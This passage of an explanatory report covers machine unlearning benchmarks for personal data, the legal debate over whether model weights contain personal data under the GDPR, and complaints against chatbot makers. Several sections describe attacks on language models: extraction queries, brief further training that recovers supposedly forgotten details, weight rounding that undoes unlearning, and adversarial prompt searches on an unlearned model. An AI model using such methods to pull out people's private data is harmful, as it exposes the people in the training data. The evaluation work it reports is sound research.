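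| Training it to say it does not know | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| NPO | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |

The model trained to say that it does not know would pass a test of direct questions, yet it could still fill in most of the blanks. Telling the model to forget gave the lowest scores, but this only suppresses the knowledge, since the weights do not change. It also depends on how well a model follows instructions. On Phi-3, a smaller model, the overall score fell only from 51.8 to 36.0.

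Removing several people at once was much harder. Gradient ascent began to severely damage the model with 30 people, and NPO could not remove a group without harming the rest. A developer that receives thousands of requests would face this problem constantly.

### Deleting one fact and keeping the rest

TOFU and RWKU both test the removal of everything about a person, but Mira may want the model to forget her mobile number and not her clinic. *FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) covers both cases. It uses 1,000 invented actors and directors, 200 in each of five languages, with 20 separate facts about each, including an address, a phone number and an email address. In one version of the test, the method must remove every fact about a person. In the other, it must remove some facts about a person and keep the rest.

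The table shows their results for a model with 1 billion weights. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how many short word sequences the reply shares with the correct answer. A wrong answer phrased like the correct one still scores about 30, which is also the retrained model's score on facts that were not in its training data.

| Model | Whole people: to forget | Whole people: to keep | Single facts: to forget | Single facts: to keep |
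|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| Retrained without the data | 29.2 | 86.3 | 31.3 | 83.6 |
| Gradient ascent plus training on the retain set | 63.8 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| Gradient ascent, with answers on the retain set held steady | 38.1 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Training to say it does not know | 0.1 | 92.3 | 65.4 | 89.8 |

When the target was a whole person, all three methods removed more of the information to be forgotten than of the information to be kept. When the targets were single facts, the two methods based on gradient ascent damaged both kinds of information equally, so they did not remove a person's phone number while preserving facts about that person's film career. A model with 3 billion weights did not show this difference, so model size may be part of the problem.

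The score of 0.1 in the last row is far from the 29.2 of a retrained model, though it may look like perfect forgetting. When asked for the birth date of an invented actor, the retrained model confidently gave a wrong one, while the model trained to refuse said it was not well versed in the subject. Savelli and colleagues point out that such a refusal is a telltale sign that the model once had the data.

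They also cite earlier work showing that unlearning in one language does not necessarily carry over to others. Their own tables pool results from the five languages, so the tables do not show whether a model that has forgotten someone in English would still answer questions about them in Italian.

### Names and photographs

Many current models accept pictures as well as text, so a stranger can also ask about someone by supplying a photograph. *PRMU* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning in these vision-language models on 1,080 public figures, who range from very famous to fairly obscure by the standards of an international ranking. As in RWKU, the unlearning method gets no training data, only a name and one photograph. The test includes questions with and without a picture of the person, as well as 14 kinds of attack question. Chen and colleagues say they used public figures because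 nobody could publish a test built on private people's data.

For each target, the team chose five neighbours, people with a similar occupation, nationality, birth year, level of fame and appearance. The table shows the results of using gradient ascent to remove 150 people together from Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion weights. Scores come from ordinary text questions and range from 0 to 1.

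| Whose facts | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 150 people to forget | 0.777 | 0.593 | 0.184 |
| Their neighbours | 0.752 | 0.585 | 0.167 |
| Unrelated people | 0.763 | 0.600 | 0.163 |

The model had become worse at answering questions about people in general and had hardly forgotten anybody in particular. Removing one person at a time was more selective, with a loss of 0.254 for the target and 0.100 for unrelated people. Chen and colleagues' own method, which applies its changes only when the question seems to concern the target, cut the score for the 150 people to 0.399, but it also cut the neighbours' score to 0.578.

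Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the 150 people barely changed, from 94.6% before unlearning to 94.3% after gradient ascent. A model that can no longer write down a fact may still be able to pick it from a list.

### Sixty people and the links between their records

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents IDUnlearn-Bench, the most thorough test of this kind. It covers 60 synthetic people, each with 25 personal details and about 24 images, including faces, fingerprints, travel and medical documents, and a picture linking them to another person in the set. The team fine-tuned six open vision-language models, with 2 to 13 billion weights, on 10,050 direct questions and answers about these people. They then applied seven unlearning methods, in nine variants, to make the models forget either one person or five.

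Afterwards they asked 4,860 questions, 81 per person, which fall into four families:

- Attribute access starts from a name, face or fingerprint and asks for a detail, such as an ID number.
- Identity access goes the other way, from a detail or a document to the person's name. In some of the documents, the team has masked the name.
- Identity binding shows two items, such as two photographs or a face and a document, and asks whether they belong to the same person.
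- Identity reconstruction combines clues, for instance by asking for the friend of a given person who has a certain attribute.

The model trained only on direct questions of the first kind, so a method that just blocks those questions should fail on the others.

One of the better methods finds the weights that matter more for the people to be forgotten than for everyone else, then changes only those. The language-masked variant changes weights only in the part of the model that handles text. The table shows how using this variant to remove five people affected the percentage of questions Qwen3-VL-4B answered correctly.

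| Kind of question | Five people: before the model learned them | Five people: after learning | Five people: after unlearning | Other 55: after learning | Other 55: after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute access | 10.48 | 98.57 | 44.76 | 100.00 | 93.68 |
| Identity access | 20.91 | 70.00 | 49.09 | 72.81 | 69.50 |
| Identity binding | 0.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 82.05 | 81.59 |
| Identity reconstruction | 24.44 | 71.11 | 75.56 | 71.92 | 66.26 |

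Direct recall of the five people fell by more than half, and recall of the other 55 fell only a little, so the method looks fairly selective on the first row alone. But the model could still name a person from their details about half the time, and reconstruction from clues rose from 71.11% to 75.56%. That rise is only two more correct answers out of the 45 reconstruction questions about the five people. More importantly, reconstruction did not fall, and stayed about three times as high as before the model had learned anything about these people.

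The binding row is weaker evidence because the correct answer to every binding question is yes, so a model that always answers yes scores 100%. One of the other models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, did this before it had learned about any of the 60 people.

Sun and colleagues also tested pairs of a person and a detail for which the model had originally been able to give either one from the other. After they applied the language-masked method, Qwen3-VL-4B could still give the detail for 40% of the people, but it could name the person from the detail every time. If Mira's developer tested only whether the model gives her number, it could miss that a stranger could type in the number and get her name. Testing by name alone can also miss details that the model still gives in response to a face or fingerprint. In the 2-billion-weight version, a name recovered 24.64% of the details that the model had known, a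 face 55.07% and a fingerprint 40.58%, and at least one of the three recovered 71.01%.

Other methods were worse at removing the five people while preserving recall of the rest. On Qwen3-VL-4B, NPO left direct recall of the five at 97.14%. A method that scrambles the model's internal signals cut it to 12.38%, but recall of the other 55 people fell to 9.09%, so the model had forgotten most of what it knew about them too. In the 8-billion-weight version, the masked methods returned reconstruction nearly to its starting level, but the model also lost about a third of its direct answers about other people.

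The best result came from LLaVA-1.5-7B. A variant that changed only the vision part of the model cut direct recall of the five people to 25.71% and kept recall of the others at 93.90%. Reconstruction dropped to 13.33%, well below the 62.22% that the model scored before it was trained on any of these people. A gap that large means the unlearning went too far, and it might reveal who was removed.

Some of the leaks that Sun and colleagues count are probably guesses. They report leaks of gender in every case and of medication in 98.67%, but 41 of the 60 people take no medication, so a guess of "none" is usually correct. Unique details such as ID numbers and addresses leaked much less often, in 30.67% and 32.00% of cases. Testing a model that had learned only the other 55 people's data would show how much of this is guessing, but the results do not include such a test.

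### Facts that come back

Some attackers can train a model further as well as question it. In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion weights on Enron emails and news articles, then applied 19 unlearning methods to the personal details in the emails. They asked for each detail directly, then with a few examples in the prompt, and then after brief further training on 50 examples. The table shows the percentage of details recovered after each method was used to unlearn a fifth of the data.

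| Model | Asked directly | With examples in the prompt | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.53 | 29.94 | 60.60 |
| Never trained on the emails | 0.02 | 4.95 | 13.14 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49 | 0.49 | 54.27 |
| NPO | 0.49 | 0.24 | 56.83 |
| Training towards a different answer | 0.00 | 30.61 | 65.98 |
| Scrambling the internal signals | 0.00 | 0.00 | 18.32 |

After unlearning with gradient ascent or NPO, models appeared to have forgotten the personal details when asked directly. After a little more training, both revealed nearly as many details as the model that had not undergone unlearning. Scrambling the model's internal signals held up far better against further training, but it lowered the model's score on questions about the news from 27.35 to 8.35.

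The team calls this shallow forgetting. They compared the signals in each layer before and after unlearning and found that most methods had mainly changed the last layers. The middle layers still carried the information, so further training only had to reconnect it to the output. Their own method, which tries to change several layers at once, cut recovery to 30.39% and harmed the model much less than scrambling did.

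Forgetting also spread to people who were not on the list. The researchers applied gradient ascent to only a fifth of the details, but when asked directly, the model stopped giving the other four-fifths too. Those came back at almost the same rate as the listed fifth. A detail tended to disappear if training on it would push the weights in the same direction as training on the listed ones. Whether people had emailed each other at Enron made no difference. The questions all followed one template, so the model may also have learned to stop answering that kind of question. Either way, a score near zero is weak evidence that the method dealt with any one person's data.

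Further training requires either an open model or a company that lets customers fine-tune its models, but changing the numerical precision requires only the weights. People often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper computers. Unlearning may change each weight only slightly, and rounding can then erase the change. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.5012 to 0.5009, for example, both values would round to 0.50. Chen and colleagues cite work by Zhang and others (2025, not the NPO team) that found catastrophic failures of unlearning after such rounding. Somebody could cause such a failure by accident when compressing a model to fit on a laptop.

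Tests now include an attacker who retrains the model. *RepSelect* (2026) removes a model's knowledge of ten famous people in the RWKU benchmark, then lets an attacker retrain the model on a random half of the passages about them.

### Could the test itself supply the answer?

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), three of whom had helped create TOFU, argue that such results may not show what they seem to. They say that an attack can add information to a model as well as extract it, that the result depends on the form of the question, and that some tests contain patterns that give away the answer.

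They illustrate the first objection with an earlier attack on a model that had supposedly forgotten dangerous biology. The attackers had a program search for 100 tokens to place before each question, after which the model got about 55% of nearly 1,300 multiple-choice questions right. Picking one option out of four takes two bits, so the correct answers amount to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits.

Each of the 100 tokens comes from a vocabulary of about 32,000 and can encode about 15 bits, so the added text could hold about 1,500 bits, in principle enough for all the answers. To test whether it contained them, the team trained one copy of a small model on the test's answers and searched for the added text that worked best on that copy. Placing the same text before the questions raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, although nobody had trained the original on the answers.

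The results depended just as much on the question format. With the biology attack, accuracy was 53.9% when the model picked a lettered option and 26.3% when it wrote the answer itself. The format also changed which of two unlearning methods looked better.

For the third objection, they turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained a model on the questions about some of its fictional authors. The model also got better at questions about the other authors, which it had not been trained on. The authors are unconnected, so the gain must come from patterns in how GPT-4 wrote the questions. A model could therefore appear to remember a forgotten author when it has only learned those patterns.

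PrivUn partly answers the first objection because it gives the same further training to a model that never saw the emails. That model recovered 13.14% of the details, against more than 54% for most of the unlearned models. The further training can explain the 13%, perhaps because many email addresses are easy to guess from a name, but not the rest. The later tests also use several question formats, and the unchanged multiple-choice scores in PRMU show why this is necessary. Give-away patterns should be less of a problem in FAME, which uses a name generator and random phone numbers, so one actor's details should be a poor clue to another's. Nobody has yet repeated Feng and colleagues' experiment on FAME.

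Tests of image generators need the same kind of control. A developer can erase a celebrity so that the name produces a stranger's face, and the model would then pass a test that uses only the name as a prompt. An attacker with photographs of the celebrity could still search for a new description that brings the face back, as Textual Inversion does. But Textual Inversion can also make a model draw a subject it never trained on, so recovering the face this way shows that the erasure failed only if it is easier, or the likeness is better, than with a model that never trained on the celebrity.

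Feng and colleagues note that unlearning has failed if a test shows that the model still has a training text memorized, but a test that finds nothing doesn't prove that unlearning worked, because a different question might still reveal memorized text. Sun and colleagues accept the same limit for IDUnlearn-Bench, where a low score does not prove that the model has lost all trace of a person.

### Someone like Mira

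None of these tests covers a private person whose details a large commercial model learned from a few web pages. TOFU, FAME and IDUnlearn-Bench use invented people, and the researchers trained the model on them shortly before trying to remove them. RWKU and PRMU use facts from pretraining, but only about public figures. PrivUn comes closest because it uses emails from Enron, whose employees were mostly ordinary people, but the researchers also fine-tuned the model on those emails first. The models in all six tests have at most 13 billion weights.

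RWKU and PRMU exclude people like Mira by design. They keep only questions that a chosen model answers correctly before unlearning, because otherwise there would be nothing to forget. A number that the model gives once in a thousand tries would fail that check, though an attacker who asked often enough would probably still get it. A suitable test would have to measure the probability of her number before and after unlearning, across many wordings of the question, and compare it with the probability of random numbers in the same format. For most commercial models, only the developer could run such a test, and Mira would have to give the developer her number first.

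## Whether a trained model contains personal data in law

Mira can ask a developer to erase her personal data, but her request covers the model only if the law treats its weights as containing that data. In that case, storing the model and letting others download it both count as processing under the GDPR, and the developer may have to remove her data from the weights. Otherwise, her request covers only the training set and the model's outputs, and changing those does not alter the weights.

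### The Hamburg argument

The data protection commissioner of Hamburg, a German city-state, argued in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) that a language model's weights store no personal data. The commissioner accepts that the GDPR covers the collection of training data and whatever a chatbot writes about a person. The Danish data protection authority had taken a similar view of models in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

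A model stores fragments of text called tokens rather than whole names. "Mia Müller" is stored only as fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and "Mü" also begins *Mühe*, the German word for effort. A single token reveals nothing about a person, just as a single letter in an address book reveals nothing. The information lies in the order of the tokens, and training adjusts how likely each token is to follow others. If a model produces Mira's eight digits after her name far more often than any other eight digits, it contains her number in a usable form. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) describes the prompt as the key that identifies the person.

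The commissioner replies that the links between tokens record general patterns of language. For example, "ller" often follows "Mü" because Müller is a common surname, and training strips out the reference to any particular Müller. The EU's Court of Justice had not ruled on language models, so the commissioner looked at its rulings on IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. In each case the data pointed to a particular person or to something belonging to one, which a model's weights do not do.

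Müller is a convenient example because the name is common, but general patterns of language cannot explain how GPT-4o got the exact date of birth right for 83% of the famous people in Staufer and Morehouse's test. The 2017 exam ruling also supports the view that a model can contain personal data. The court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. A date of birth relates to a person by its content, whatever the developer meant the weights to do. Germany's federal commissioner, BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

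The Hamburg commissioner also argues that a model generates every answer afresh instead of looking up a record, and that no key can restore its training data the way a key fully restores an encrypted file. The training data as a whole cannot be restored, because a model has far too few weights to hold it. But Mira's complaint would concern one phone number, and a model that reliably produces that number discloses it just as a database would.

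The argument about effort is harder to dismiss. In its 2016 ruling on IP addresses, the Court of Justice held that a means of identifying someone does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. The commissioner argues that extraction attacks may be excluded on both grounds. They require expertise, and the attacker needs the training data to tell real details from invented ones. One well-known attack cost only about $200 in queries, but the commissioner notes that this excludes the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they used for checking. Getting round a developer's safeguards might also be a crime in Germany.

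For someone like Mira, much of this is right. An attacker who gets hundreds of different phone numbers from a chatbot has no easy way to find hers. But anyone can learn a politician's date of birth by asking a chatbot, and can check the answer in an encyclopedia. People who run an open model on their own computers also have no developer's safeguards to get round. Even the commissioner advises organisations that run a language model to protect it against extraction.

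### Song lyrics and photographs in the weights

Two courts dealt with a similar question in copyright law in November 2025. In Munich, the music rights society GEMA sued OpenAI because its chatbot reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in reply to simple prompts. OpenAI's defence resembled the Hamburg argument. It said that its models stored no particular texts and that their weights reflected what they had learned from the whole training set. The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so the weights must contain copies of them. It held that these still counted as copies even though they took the form of probabilities spread over many weights, because a user could make the lyrics appear.

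A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the United Kingdom. The judge held that the weights contained only patterns learned in training, and that something that had never contained a copy could not be an infringing copy. But Getty had not argued that the weights stored its pictures. The court therefore did not decide how the law would treat the roughly 100 training pictures that researchers had extracted from an early version of Stable Diffusion. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal.

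According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the music site laut.de, the Munich ruling was also under appeal in July 2026, when the same court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against the music generator Suno. The Suno ruling is not final either.

Neither November ruling binds a data protection authority, and copyright law has a different test. Copyright protects the wording of a song, so a model that only paraphrased the lyrics might not hold a copy. The GDPR protects information about people, so an association between a person and a fact is enough, even if the model never reproduces a sentence from its training data. Still, if a court accepts that weights can contain a song, it is hard to see why they could not also contain a phone number.

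### The European Data Protection Board's test

The Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national supervisory authorities, for a common position. The Board replied in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It rejected the view that trained models are always anonymous, meaning that nobody can be identified from them and they fall outside the GDPR. It also declined to say that every model trained on personal data contains some, so authorities have to decide case by case.

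Some models fail at once. The Board considers that a model built to provide personal data about the people it trained on can never be anonymous, and its example is a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. For other models, two things must both be insignificant "for any data subject":

- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, including with methods that succeed only some of the time
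- the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, on purpose or by accident

The assessment must cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time, the available technology, and who can access the model. A model that anybody can download needs stronger resistance to attack than one that only a company's employees use.

The word "insignificant" comes from the paragraph of the 2016 ruling that the Hamburg commissioner also relies on. The commissioner doubts that any language model stores personal data because extraction is difficult, while the Board expects each developer to show that extraction from its own model is unlikely. The Board also considers that information can relate to a person even in a form that only a machine can read, which counters the argument about fragments. The opinion guides the authorities but does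 not bind the courts.

| Question | Hamburg commissioner | The Board, if the model is not anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Does the GDPR cover keeping a copy of the model? | No | Yes |
| Can a request for erasure reach the weights? | No, only the training data, inputs and outputs | In principle, yes |
| Can unlawful training affect a company that later uses the model? | No | Yes |

### What a developer has to show

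A developer that says its model is anonymous has to document the claim. The Board's list of evidence an authority may consider includes how the developer chose its sources and filtered out personal data, whether it used a method such as differential privacy, who audited the work, and what happened when testers attacked the model. A test shows resistance only to the attacks it covered. Output filters make it less likely that a user will obtain someone's data, but they may do nothing against a person who has the weights. If the developer cannot support its claim, the authority can find that it has broken the GDPR's accountability rule, which requires a controller to be able to prove compliance.

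In July 2025 the French regulator, CNIL, turned the test into a procedure, set out in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). The developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorized personal data, such as names or exact birth dates in the training set, duplicated or unusual records, and a large number of weights relative to the data. Finding none of these signs would not prove that a model is safe. In CNIL's example of a large language model trained on unaltered web text, the signs are enough to require attack tests.

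The developer then tries attacks in order of difficulty. CNIL gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on public text and fine-tunes it on medical reports with the names removed. Simple questions extract personal data from the public text. The hospital can stop there and treat the medical reports as equally exposed, or it can try more difficult attacks to find out how well the reports are protected. The result may therefore differ between kinds of data in the same model.

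CNIL also allows a service to fall outside the GDPR even when the model inside it does not. The provider must prevent users from accessing or copying the model by any means they could reasonably use, and must show through attack tests that the service does not reveal personal data. A commercial chatbot might meet these conditions, but a service built on an open model could not, because anyone can run the model without the service. If someone later extracts personal data, the provider may have to report a breach within 72 hours, and CNIL may require it to retrain or withdraw the model. A provider that had done a careful analysis would not necessarily be at fault.

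### When the training was unlawful

Scraping pages about Mira requires a legal basis under the GDPR. If a developer had none, the Board's opinion allows an authority to order the developer to erase part of the data set or, if that is not possible, the whole data set or the model. The order must be proportionate, so the authority can consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

The Board also expects a company that builds a service on somebody else's model to check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has already found a violation. How thorough the check should be depends on the risk to the people in the data. The Hamburg commissioner would place the whole responsibility on the developer.

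The two positions agree when a model is in fact anonymous. The Board accepts that the GDPR then does not apply to using the model, even if the training broke the law, though an authority can still act against the training. Developers therefore have a strong reason to claim anonymity, but the Board warns that the claim alone is not enough.

### Who has to be able to identify the person

In September 2025 the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for one holder and not for another. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data may not be personal for a recipient that has no reasonable way to find out who is behind the codes, but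 remain personal for the body that holds the key.

This could help a company that uses a model only through a well-protected service. It is less helpful to a developer, which can compare the model's answers with its training data, or to anyone who runs an open model. Deloitte had the comments without the names, whereas someone who asks a model about Mira Tolvane already has her name. If the model answers with her phone number, the name and number together identify her to anyone.

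In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing this approach into the definition of personal data. Whether data was personal would have depended on whether the organisation holding it could identify the person. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor objected that the change went further than the court had and might encourage companies to look for loopholes. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a draft by the member states had dropped the new definition by February 2026.

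The member states' agreed position, which the Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026, also keeps the existing wording. A Council working paper describes a new Article 29a that would instead move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the GDPR's introductory recitals into its binding articles, and would have the Board give an opinion on when coded data count as anonymous. The present definition and the Board's test apply until negotiations with Parliament are over.

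### The politician, Mira and the file of her face

A large language model almost certainly contains personal data about a famous politician. It will give the politician's birthday, career and family in answer to an ordinary question, and these facts are personal data even though newspapers have already published them. The Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data, so the politician's data alone means the model is not anonymous. Most large chatbots would probably fail the test for this reason.

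This also helps Mira, because the developer cannot avoid the GDPR by calling its model anonymous. But a right to have her data erased from the weights depends on whether they contain anything about her, and a model can contain the politician's birthday without containing Mira's phone number. If it gave her number once in a thousand replies, an attacker who asked a thousand times would probably see it, and the claim that the likelihood of obtaining it is insignificant would look weak. But the Board sets no numerical limit. If a model had VaultGemma's guarantee and her number appeared in three training sequences, it would give the number in at most one in 250,000 replies. An attacker would then need at least 170,000 tries for an even chance of seeing it and would still have to recognize it, so an authority could reasonably call the risk insignificant.

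Only the developer can measure these probabilities, so the Board's emphasis on documentation matters more to Mira than its definition of anonymity. An authority investigating her complaint can ask for the developer's tests and treat missing ones as a violation, even if nobody has extracted her number.

If the answer that she is a physiotherapist is only a guess, or the answer includes a made-up criminal conviction, the model's weights may hold nothing about her. The answer is still personal data because it is about an identifiable person, whether or not it is true. The Hamburg commissioner and the Board agree on this, and she can ask the company that runs the chatbot to correct the answer.

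The LoRA file fine-tuned on her 20 photographs is the easiest of the three cases. Its maker trained it to reproduce the face of one person in the training data, as in the Board's example of the imitated voice. The Hamburg argument would not exempt it either, because the file's whole function is to depict her, not to record general patterns from millions of texts. A bland filename might hide her identity from a stranger who downloads it, but the person who made it knows whose face it is, and so would anyone who recognized her in the pictures.

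If the original image model never trained on a photograph of Mira, it holds no personal data about her, and she has nothing to ask its developer to erase. The same is true of an image editor that works from an uploaded photograph, where the personal data are the upload and the resulting picture.

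## What a person can demand under the GDPR, and what enforcement has achieved

Mira can make demands of a chatbot company even if she has never used its chatbot, because the GDPR protects anyone whose personal data a company processes. Her rights cover her data in the pages the company scraped and in the answers its chatbot gives about her, as well as in the model's weights if they contain any. The company must respond within a month, free of charge, and may take two more months if the request is complicated.

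### Four rights and a duty to be accurate

Under Article 15, people can ask whether a company is processing data about them and get a copy. The company must also explain why it uses the data, who receives them and, as far as it knows, where they came from. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected.

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure in certain situations, for instance if the company no longer needs the data or processed it unlawfully. The right does not apply where keeping the data is necessary for freedom of expression and information. A politician who wanted a well-documented scandal erased from a model would probably lose on this ground, but Mira's mobile number is unlikely to be of public interest.

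Article 21 gives people a right to object, which matters for training because developers usually rely on "legitimate interests". This legal basis lets a company use data without consent as long as the person's interests do not outweigh its own. Once someone objects for reasons specific to their situation, the company must stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. If it cannot, the person can also demand erasure. This balance may change. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a leaked proposal from Ireland, which holds the presidency of the Council of the EU, would put AI companies' interests ahead of people's rights. noyb is an Austrian campaign group that brings data-protection complaints, and it is describing a proposal it opposes.

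The accuracy principle in Article 5 applies even if nobody makes a request. A company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account what it uses the data for.

The table shows what each right would mean for a chatbot company. The middle column applies only if the weights contain Mira's data.

| Right | Training data | Weights | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
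| Access | Find the pages about her and give her a copy | Measure how readily the model produces her details | Show her what the chatbot tells people about her |
| Correction | Correct or drop a page that is wrong | Train the model towards the right answer | Replace the false statement |
| Erasure | Delete the pages | Unlearn them or retrain | Stop giving out the detail |
| Objection | Leave her out of the next training run | Stop using her data in this form | Stop producing answers about her |

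Under Article 11, the rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply if the company can show that it cannot identify the person in its data, unless the person supplies information that allows it to do so. Mira could supply her name, her number and the address of the newsletter page.

### What companies offer people without an account

OpenAI began to offer such rights to non-users under pressure from the Garante, Italy's supervisory authority, which temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. The Garante agreed to lift the ban if OpenAI told everyone whose data it used for training, including non-users, what it was doing (Chiara, 2025). OpenAI also had to set up ways for people to have data corrected or erased.

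OpenAI now has a web form where anyone can ask it to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's answers. Google accepts requests to correct false statements about people in answers from its chatbot, Gemini, and Meta has a form for people whose details it got from other sources. On its form, OpenAI asks for prompts that made ChatGPT mention the person. Someone who has already seen a false answer can provide these, but Mira may not know which question would bring up her number, or that it would take hundreds of tries.

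One person's attempt to get more than this took nearly two years. In June 2023 they asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data about them that it had used to train any model. They were not satisfied with the reply and complained to the Dutch supervisory authority, which passed the case to Ireland. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) sets out what OpenAI eventually told them, in October and November 2024:

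- Its training data do not link information to particular identities, and it has no index for looking people up as a search engine does.
- It can search for a specific verified identifier, such as an email address, but this would not find everything about the person.
- It had searched for this person's email address and found nothing.
- It would filter their verified personal data out of future training runs.

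The Irish regulator asked the person to get in touch if they were still dissatisfied. It heard nothing, so it treated the complaint as withdrawn and closed the case in May 2025 without deciding whether searching for one email address is enough to satisfy Article 15.

The same search would find nothing about Mira if OpenAI looked only for her email address, because the newsletter gives her mobile number instead. If it searched for the number, it could probably find all three copies and filter them out of future training data. Models already trained on the newsletter would not change.

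### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian supervisory authority that ChatGPT was giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the public figure. Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date and to disclose where it came from. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and offered only to block data on certain prompts, such as those containing his name.

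Blocking a person's name would also stop true answers about them, as happened with "David Mayer". In *AI hallucinations* (2025), noyb objects that blocking leaves the false information in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company keeps internally as well as data it shares.

That objection is strong only if the weights associate Schrems with a wrong date, and the model may have guessed instead. The accuracy principle is a firmer basis for the complaint because it applies to the answer whether the model stored the date or guessed it. OpenAI could also train the model to give the right date or to answer "I don't know". This is feasible for one person but harder for everyone who asks, because tests of unlearning found that models get worse at answering questions about other people when many people are removed at once.

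The Austrian authority first tried to settle the case. noyb asked it to keep the complaint in Austria, but in September 2024 the authority concluded that the case was not solely an Austrian matter. noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, records that the Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. In late October 2026, two and a half years after the filing, noyb's list of its AI cases, *Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the complaint as pending.

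### A false murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office, attracted press attention or been accused of a crime. He asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him in Norway, it replied that two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that a court had convicted him of murdering them and attempting to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison.

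Some details were right, including that he comes from Trondheim, that he has three sons, and roughly how far apart they are in age. The Decoder notes that it is unclear where ChatGPT got these facts. Trondheim is a plausible guess for a Norwegian name because it is one of Norway's largest cities, but several correct details together make pure guessing less likely.

OpenAI sent Holmen a standard reply when he complained. noyb then asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the false output and fine-tune its model to stop it producing inaccurate results about him. noyb also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data and suggested a fine. OpenAI said it was reviewing the case and researching ways to make its models more accurate.

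OpenAI also warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. noyb argues that a disclaimer does not exempt a company from the accuracy principle. A task force of European regulators said in May 2024 that such warnings help but are not enough to satisfy the principle.

The GDPR covers an invented statement about someone only if the statement is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. A comic poem in which Holmen robs a bank might fall outside the GDPR. The murder story probably would not, since it used his full name and home town, gave a date and a prison sentence, and read like a summary of press reports.

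noyb's remedy fits this case better than it would fit Mira's phone number. No true secret is left in the weights for an attacker to recover, so it would be enough to change the answer. An authority would still find compliance hard to check, because a false story might appear in only one reply in a thousand.

ChatGPT has since begun searching the web when asked about people, and noyb accepts that it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. But the original conversation still existed when noyb filed the complaint, and OpenAI uses conversations for training by default. A made-up claim with no source in the training data could therefore have become training data itself. In late November 2026, noyb's page on the case listed it as pending before the Irish regulator. The page's latest entry was from June 2025.

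### Why the cases go to Ireland

All three complaints ended up in Dublin because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. When a company processes data across several EU countries, the supervisory authority in the country of its main or only EU establishment takes the lead under Article 56. People can still complain to their own authority, which then passes the case on and can comment on the draft decision. The rule saves companies from dealing with dozens of regulators. It also means the Irish regulator handles most cases against OpenAI, Google, Meta and X, which all have their European headquarters in Ireland.

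Complainants have tried to keep their cases from going to the Irish regulator. In the Holmen case, noyb told the Norwegian authority that OpenAI's Irish office was mostly a sales team, with 22 staff on LinkedIn, and did not make the decisions about the model. The complaint still went to the Irish regulator. Olejnik, a security researcher who complained in Poland about invented details in a biography of him, used a similar argument.

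The rule also defeated the only fine that any European authority had imposed over ChatGPT's launch. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. According to the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (2024), it may also have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment-card details. The Garante investigated, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI

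- had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started
- had not properly told people how it used their data
- had no system for checking users' ages
- had not reported the breach to the Garante
- had not run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023

The Garante also ordered a six-month campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online.

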